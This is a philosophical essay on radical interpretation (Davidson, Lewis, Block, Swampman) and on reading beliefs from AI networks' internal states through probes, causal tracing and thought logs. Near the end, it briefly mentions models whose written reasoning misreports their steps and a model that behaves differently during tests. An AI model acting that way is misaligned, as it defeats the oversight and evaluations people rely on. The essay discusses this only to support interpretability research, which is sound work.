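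Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, explains how an interpretivist could accept Peacocke's verdict. He defines interpretivism as the view that a person believes something if and only if a suitably informed ideal interpreter would be disposed to say so, and that we can know this without investigation. The definition doesn't specify what information the interpreter has. If learning that someone's skull was empty would make us stop thinking that they have beliefs, we can tell her that it is empty. But we can't tell her what anyone thinks, or the view becomes trivial. This restriction would be a problem if the Martians' intentions were essential to the story, because she would first have to know that the Martians were thinkers and not puppets of the Venusians, and so on. Byrne replies that we can leave the Martians out. If we shrank the computer to the size of a brain and put it in the skull, our opinion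 of the body's mental life should stay the same.

Davidson can't use this defence, because he thought an interpreter never needed to look inside anyone's head. He would have to say that the body means what it seems to mean. Byrne finds Peacocke's verdict debatable. It is more debatable if the computer is moved into the skull, since the body could then pass for a person with an unusual brain, though the list would still look suspicious.

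In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block describes a machine that takes all its replies from a stored list of conversations. Its programmers write down every conversation that people could type in an hour in which one party always replies sensibly. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types out its second sentence. After the next remark, it looks for conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The machine can converse sensibly on any topic, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". He credits any clever pun it makes to the programmer who thought of it.

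Nobody could build this machine, because it would have to store every possible hour-long conversation. With 100 sentences in an hour and 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences to choose from, that makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. Block answers that his opponents make a claim about what intelligence is, so a possible counterexample is enough. He accepts that Martians who matched us in conversation but reasoned in quite different ways would be intelligent. He claims only that at least one way of producing sensible replies doesn't count as intelligent.

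Block was writing about intelligence, not meaning, but his case threatens Davidson's premise because Davidson attributed meanings and beliefs together. Davidson's interpreter would therefore credit the machine with Aunt Bertha's opinions as well as her words. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processing, shows it to be unintelligent. One behavioural difference is that the machine falls silent when its stored conversations run out. Block had anticipated this objection and answered that people can't converse for 500 years either, and that the programmers could in principle provide for any length of time.

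Interpretivists can answer Block's example more easily if they let the interpreter examine the machine, since nobody who saw how it selected its sentences would credit it with Aunt Bertha's opinions. Byrne considers a weak form of interpretivism on which something thinks if an informed ideal interpreter would judge that it does. He compares this view with Alan Turing's proposal to test machines by conversation, and suspects that the view can be made very hard to refute with examples. But it avoids Block's example only if the interpreter's information goes beyond behaviour.

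### A double with no past

Davidson himself supplied the most awkward case for his view. In "Knowing One's Own Mind" (1987), he imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp while he stands nearby. The lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into a physical replica of him, made of different molecules. This Swampman goes home in Davidson's place and apparently carries on with his philosophical work (quoted in Millikan 2014, *On Swampkinds*). Nobody notices the change, but Davidson held that Swampman can't recognise Davidson's friends, because he has never met them, and means nothing by the sounds he makes, because he never learned any words. As Leclerc (2005) explains, someone can recognise a friend or know what "house" means only if he existed earlier, when he met the friend or learned the word.

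Swampman matches Davidson internally as well as in behaviour, and differs only in his past. A radical interpreter would get the same responses from him as from Davidson, and would arrive at the same theory. Yet Davidson had held that a fully informed interpreter would miss nothing about a speaker's meaning. Lepore and Ludwig noticed the conflict, but *Swampman, response-dependence, and meaning* argues that they underestimated it, because Davidson held two incompatible accounts, both of which tie the meaning of words to how someone responds to them. Roughly, one account seems to depend on how an interpreter could respond, and the other on how the speaker did respond while learning.

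Davidson could have given up his verdict that Swampman means nothing by his words. The verdict is hard to believe when Swampman says "The kettle is boiling" and takes it off the heat. It is more convincing for names and memories. When Swampman calls someone "Ernie", only another man's past connects the name with Ernie. Davidson's reason for the verdict also becomes weaker with time, since after a few months in the house Swampman would have met the friends and used the words.

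Davidson could instead have counted past behaviour as behaviour. Swampman has never said "house" in front of a house, so behaviour over a lifetime would distinguish him from Davidson, and the second premise would survive. Meaning would also stay public, because a passer-by could have seen the lightning that created Swampman. But Davidson also said that "readily observable behavior" determines meaning, and an interpreter who meets a stranger cannot readily observe his childhood and has to presume that he had one.

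### Beliefs that never show

Byrne criticises interpretivism, although he defends it against the puppet case. In one of his objections, a woman walking alone in the woods glimpses a rabbit in the long grass, gives no sign of it, goes on thinking about Quine and soon forgets the animal. For a moment she believed that there was a rabbit ahead, but nothing she did reveals this. The belief is hard to deny because if she had met a hunter on the path, she would have told him about the rabbit.

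So the ideal interpreter has to know what the woman would have done as well as what she did, and nobody can learn all of that by watching her. Byrne doubts that looking inside her brain would guarantee an answer either. Even if a light marked "rabbit" had gone on there, we could not be sure in advance that an interpreter who knew this would know what she believed.

He presents this as an objection to interpretivism, not to the claim that mental facts depend on dispositions to behave. These two views differ in the same way as the two readings of the question about behaviour at the start. Everything the woman would do might settle what she believes, even if no interpreter could find it out. Internal facts would then be useful evidence, since a record of her brain might be the best guide to what she would have told the hunter.

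### Lewis starts from all the physical facts

Lewis's *Radical Interpretation* (1974), a response to Davidson's paper of the same name, asks how the physical facts about a person determine what he believes, what he wants and what his sentences mean. Lewis starts with all the physical facts about a man called Karl, including his movements, his particles, his surroundings as they affect him, his history, and what he would do in other circumstances. From these we have to work out three things: Karl's beliefs and desires as expressed in our language, those beliefs and desires as expressed in his, and the meanings of his sentences. Lewis says we may imagine someone who does this, but only as a way of dramatising the question of how the physical facts determine the rest.

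The solution has to satisfy six constraints, as nearly as possible:

1. Charity: Karl believes and wants what he should, given his life history of evidence and training, and makes the mistakes we would have made in his place.
2. Rationalization: his beliefs and desires give him good reasons for the way he moves, as in decision theory.
3. Truthfulness: he and his neighbours share a convention of speaking the truth. If a word means that a lion is present, he wants to avoid saying it when there is no lion, and believes there is one when he hears it.
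4. Generativity: a finite set of rules, preferably simple and uniform, gives the truth conditions of his sentences.
5. Manifestation: his beliefs normally show in what he is disposed to say.
6. Triangle: if one of his sentences has the same truth condition as one of ours, he believes what it expresses to the same degree in either language.

Lewis took these from common sense and left out specialised science because he thought a theory built on new findings about the brain would no longer be about what we ordinarily call belief.

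Lewis treated Davidson's project as part of this larger one. Davidson starts from the sentences Karl accepts and uses the principles of charity, generativity and the triangle to find his beliefs and meanings. Lewis suspected that this part might have no definite solution by itself, because it leaves out the convention of truthfulness and does not require Karl's beliefs to explain what he does when he isn't talking. He preferred to work out Karl's beliefs and desires from all his behaviour, counting speech as just one kind of movement, and then to find the meanings that fit them.

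Dano's "Seta dun" could be about a horse or about the light reaching the speaker's eyes, and the extra constraints of truthfulness and rationalization help us choose between these theories. Suppose a neighbour comes round the barn and says "Seta dun", and Dano puts off harnessing the horse. If the words are about the horse, Dano has learned that it is eating, which is a good reason to wait. If they are about the light, he has learned only what kind of light reached his neighbour's eyes. He might infer from this that the horse is eating, but it would be odd for the whole village to talk about the light and act according to what the horse is doing. The light theory is still possible, but the two constraints together make it less plausible than it was given Dano's answers alone.

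Lewis begins with every particle in Karl's body, but his constraints use only a few of the physical facts, mainly Karl's evidence, movements and dispositions to speak. None of them refers to Karl's brain. The constraints therefore conflict over Swampman. He acts as if he believed that Ernie is an old friend, so rationalization favours giving him the belief, but his history of evidence is only minutes long, so charity counts against it. Lewis accepts that attitudes may be indeterminate when the constraints conflict like this.

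In a postscript in *Philosophical Papers*, Lewis (1983) gave internal states a larger role. He compared Karl with a mass-produced calculator. A hardware state counts as having a particular number in register 17 because of what that state does in calculators of this model. If one calculator is faulty, the state may do something else there, but we would still say the number is in the register. Similarly, Karl may believe he is a fool because he is in the state that plays the role of this belief in most human beings, even if it does not play that role in him. The best scheme of interpretation assigns attitudes to physical states across a whole kind, so two speakers who behave alike could differ in what they believe.

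Swampman would then presumably have Davidson's general beliefs, if he counts as human. Lewis admitted that it may be unclear which kind a creature belongs to, and that this is another source of indeterminacy. The problem would be serious for a language model, whose kind might be the other copies of the same program, all models with the same design, or every system trained on human writing.

### What Lewis left open

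In 1974 Lewis conceded that the truth conditions of sentences do not settle what individual words mean, at least without further constraints, so he allowed cases like Quine's "Gavagai". But he denied that two interpretations could fit all the constraints perfectly and still give Karl, the speaker being interpreted, different beliefs, desires or truth conditions. A proof that his six principles permitted this, he wrote, would show only that "we have not yet found all the constraints". He called this a credo, and no counterexample could count against it. It is still a reasonable policy for someone who is more confident that Karl has definite beliefs than that the six principles are complete.

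Lewis later added the constraint that words should stand for fairly natural properties. Stalnaker (2004), in *Lewis on Intentionality*, accepts Lewis's defence of this constraint against Putnam but doubts that it fits the rest of Lewis's view. Lewis wanted to explain thoughts first and language afterwards, without assuming that people think in sentences. But he stated the constraint as a rule about what the predicates of a language may stand for, and it is unclear how to apply it to thoughts that may have no predicates.

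How Lewis would treat "Marie dort" and the added clause "and everything is identical with itself" depends on what a truth condition is, which he left open. If it is just the possible circumstances in which a sentence is true, the clause changes nothing, and the theories with and without it agree about whole sentences. They still differ in their rules for the word "dort". The preference for simple rules favours the theory without the clause, but Lewis doubted that this preference could settle everything about words. So the wider evidence, as he used it, does little to rule out Foster's rival theories.

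### From a network's states to its beliefs

Lewis's project was imaginary because nobody has all the physical facts about Karl. Researchers can come much closer with an AI system because they can read and change every number inside it. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, therefore proposes a computational version of the project. It starts from a network's structure, weights (the numbers set by training), activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input), inputs, outputs and history, together with relevant facts about its surroundings. The aim is to work out what the system believes and wants, or what models and goals it has, if "believe" and "want" seem too human.

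The result would be what Chalmers calls a thought log. For a chess program, it might record the goal of winning, a judgement with probability 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move. A list of the system's active concepts would not be enough. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system may be representing an instruction to kill humans or not to kill them. If it represents an earthquake, it may believe that one has happened or aim to cause one. The log would also have to be selective, because anyone who believes one thing arguably believes endlessly many trivial consequences of it.

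To fill in the log, researchers need a rule for deciding what an internal state is about. Chalmers finds two ideas in most theories, that a state is about whatever it carries information about and that it is about whatever it guides behaviour towards. The state in Dano's brain that makes him say "Seta dun" would carry information about the light as reliably as about the horse, but the behaviour it leads to, such as fetching more hay, suggests that it is about the horse. Chalmers thinks information works well for perception but poorly for concepts like democracy, while behaviour often leaves several interpretations open, so a good theory will probably need both.

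Researchers already have partial methods. The experiments he describes date from 2021 to 2024, when models were far weaker than they are now.

| Method | What it could add to a thought log | What it would leave out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Causal tracing: damage a network's activity, then restore parts of it to see which bring an answer back | the place where the network stores one chosen fact | facts nobody thought to test, goals, probabilities |
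| Probing: train a small program to predict something from the network's activity | whether the network represents a chosen statement as true | statements nobody thought to test, goals, cases where the researchers don't know the truth |
| Sparse auto-encoders: re-express the activity so that only a few of many units are active at once | a running list of active concepts, including unexpected ones | how the concepts combine, and whether the system believes or wants the result |
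| Written reasoning: have the model write out its steps | whole statements, sometimes with goals and probabilities | steps it does not write down, and the truth where the text misreports them |

Editing a fact stored in a language model can change some of the related outputs and leave others as they were. Kevin Meng and colleagues (2022) used causal tracing to find where a model called GPT-J stored the Eiffel Tower's location, then altered that part so that the model put the tower in Rome. The altered model produced advice to fly to Rome to see the tower, but it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with the Eiffel Tower. An interpreter would therefore hesitate to say that the model now believed the tower was in Rome.

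A better case comes from the board game Othello. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on sequences of moves, without showing it a board, and then trained probes to predict from its activity which squares held which pieces. When they changed the activity representing a black piece on one square to represent a white piece, the network produced moves that suited a white piece there. This intervention showed that the network used the information about the board that the probes had found in its activity.

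### Charity in the training of a probe

To build a probe for belief, researchers usually start with sentences they have labelled true or false. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, give "China is bigger than the Vatican" as an example. Researchers then train the probe to predict each sentence's label using only the model's activity while it processes that sentence.

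But the labels record whether each sentence is true, not whether the model believes it. If the model is wrong about a sentence, the output of a probe that read its belief perfectly would not match the label. Researchers can use the labels only by assuming that the model is right about most of the training sentences, which is the principle of charity again. Choosing easy sentences makes this assumption safer, just as Davidson's interpreter starts with sentences about rain and horses in plain view.

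One check on an internal reading is whether it predicts what the model will say. The stability scores from the previous section, which Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad calculated from activity inside the models, did so in 30 of 36 comparisons. If each comparison were a coin toss, 30 or more successes would occur about once in 29,000 tries, but the comparisons share models and subjects, so they aren't independent. The scores therefore seem to measure something real about the models' beliefs, or quasi-beliefs, beyond how strong those beliefs are.

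### Whether indeterminacy returns inside the machine

*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a 2026 conference paper, objects that a thought log may have no single correct version. If a system's attitudes are whatever best makes sense of its behaviour and internal organisation, several incompatible sets of attitudes may do so equally well. The log would then depend on choices the interpreter made before starting. The paper concludes that we must either give up interpretivism or find stricter constraints.

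An experiment Chalmers describes can illustrate the worry. Belinda Li and colleagues (2021) trained probes on a network that read about small imaginary worlds, with sentences such as "The key is in the chest". Suppose a world contains only a key and a chest and, in one log, the network represents the chest as containing the key. In a rival log, the network's state for "chest" refers to the key, its state for "key" refers to the chest, and its state for "contains" stands for being inside. On this reading, the network represents the key as being inside the chest, so the truth condition is the same in both logs, and every activation fits both. In a larger world, the rival log would need one of the permutations from the discussion of reference, but it would fit the activations just as well.

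Someone who wants to know what the network takes to be true doesn't need to choose between these logs. The choice matters more when logs assign different probabilities to a system. This could happen with a system like Dano, whose preferences about the weather left open whether he thought sun or cloud more likely. Internal evidence might help here. If a researcher found one quantity in the system that changed with new evidence but not with the rewards at stake, and another that did the reverse, she would have good reason to read the first as the system's probabilities.

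The objection is aimed at interpretivists, and Chalmers does not have to be one. He can say that the network's state for "chest" refers to chests because the texts people trained the network on connect that state to chests. That would exclude the swapped log. This is the building-block approach, which Davidson rejected, and it needs a rule for choosing among the many causes of a state. Neither the network's complete computational record nor Dano's behaviour contains that rule.

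### Whether internal findings need behaviour

Friedman and Duede instead object that internal findings about belief are too fragile to trust unless researchers also study what a model does in many different situations. For example, researchers trained a probe for truth on positive statements, and others found that it failed on negated ones, so it was not detecting truth in general. Later work did better, but one group concluded that models represent truth along two directions in their activity, one of which depends on whether the statement is negated.

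The choice of concepts also affects what a probe finds. Friedman and Duede report that probes of the Othello network give very different results depending on whether researchers describe the squares by colour, as black or white, or relative to whose turn it is. Someone who knows whose turn it is can translate one description into the other. Similarly, a probe that seems to detect truth may be detecting what experts widely believe. Researchers can test this particular alternative with true statements that most experts reject, if they can find enough of them.

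Friedman and Duede's main worry is that probes can't distinguish believing something from accepting it for practical purposes. A climber who treats a rope as rotten because a fall would kill her may not believe that it is rotten. We could find out by asking her to use it a foot above the ground. Finding "The rope is rotten" marked as true with a probe leaves both possibilities open, because probing doesn't vary the stakes. Friedman and Duede therefore want researchers to begin with behaviour. They cite a 2025 experiment by Jiayi Geng and colleagues, who asked models about issues such as banning single-use plastics and then watched whether they chose disposable or reusable cutlery. After the models had read or argued about the subject, both their stated views and their choices shifted, which the researchers could observe without looking inside the models.

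The objection is fair to most of the methods in the table, but it does not make internal evidence redundant. One of Friedman and Duede's examples comes from fish that sense their surroundings with electric fields. Biologists had been exposing the whole fish to electrical signals. They realised that prey produces narrower signals only after they watched the fish hunt, and when they tried these, they found a filtering mechanism. They needed to observe the behaviour to know which signals to test, but they still had to look inside the fish to find the filter.

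Once researchers have tested a probe against behaviour, they may be able to use it where behaviour gives no answer. We check a thermometer against ice and boiling water and then trust it in places nobody can reach. A well-tested probe might pick up a belief that never affects what a system does, like the woman's belief about the rabbit. It might also show whether a model means something different by "safe" when a prompt does not look like a test. Both uses require the internal state to work the same way outside the situations in which researchers checked it, and this could fail for a model that behaves differently during tests.

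### Added clauses and internal states

The previous section left one rival meaning of "safe" that no prompt could distinguish from the plain one. On the rival meaning, calling something safe says that it is safe and that everything is identical with itself. Training a probe can't distinguish the two meanings either. To detect the plain meaning, a researcher labels her examples safe or unsafe. To detect the rival, she would label each example exactly as before, because the added clause is always true, so she would get the same probe and the same score. Changing the model's activity doesn't help if both meanings predict the same change in its answers.

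She could look for separate processes inside the model. If the model worked out whether something was safe and separately checked that everything was identical with itself, she might find the second process and disable it, and the model's judgements about safety might then go wrong. If she searched thoroughly and found no such process, she could rule out the theory that the model makes this check each time. But a defender of the rival interpretation could say that a single state carries the whole meaning, as the single verb "to slerth" means to sleep while the earth moves.

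Internal evidence is more helpful in deciding whether a word means "three-sided figure" or "three-angled figure", which apply to exactly the same figures. Suppose a model that handles pictures has one word for these figures, and a researcher finds that it uses the word after counting corners and never counts sides. She then has a reason to say that the word is about angles. The difference might also show in behaviour, for instance if the model failed to recognise a triangle when small patches hid its corners. The identity clause has no such effect, because it gives the model nothing to count or check.

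To exclude the clause, the interpreter needs a principle that a state's meaning includes only what affects how the system produces or uses that state. Under this principle, "bachelor" would still mean an unmarried man even if a model had only one state for it, since whether a man is married affects whether the model enters that state. Behaviour alone gives some support for applying the principle to "safe", but an interpreter who can look inside the model can also check that no hidden process implements the clause. She still has to assume the principle, and a defender of the rival meaning can accept everything she finds in the model but reject the principle.
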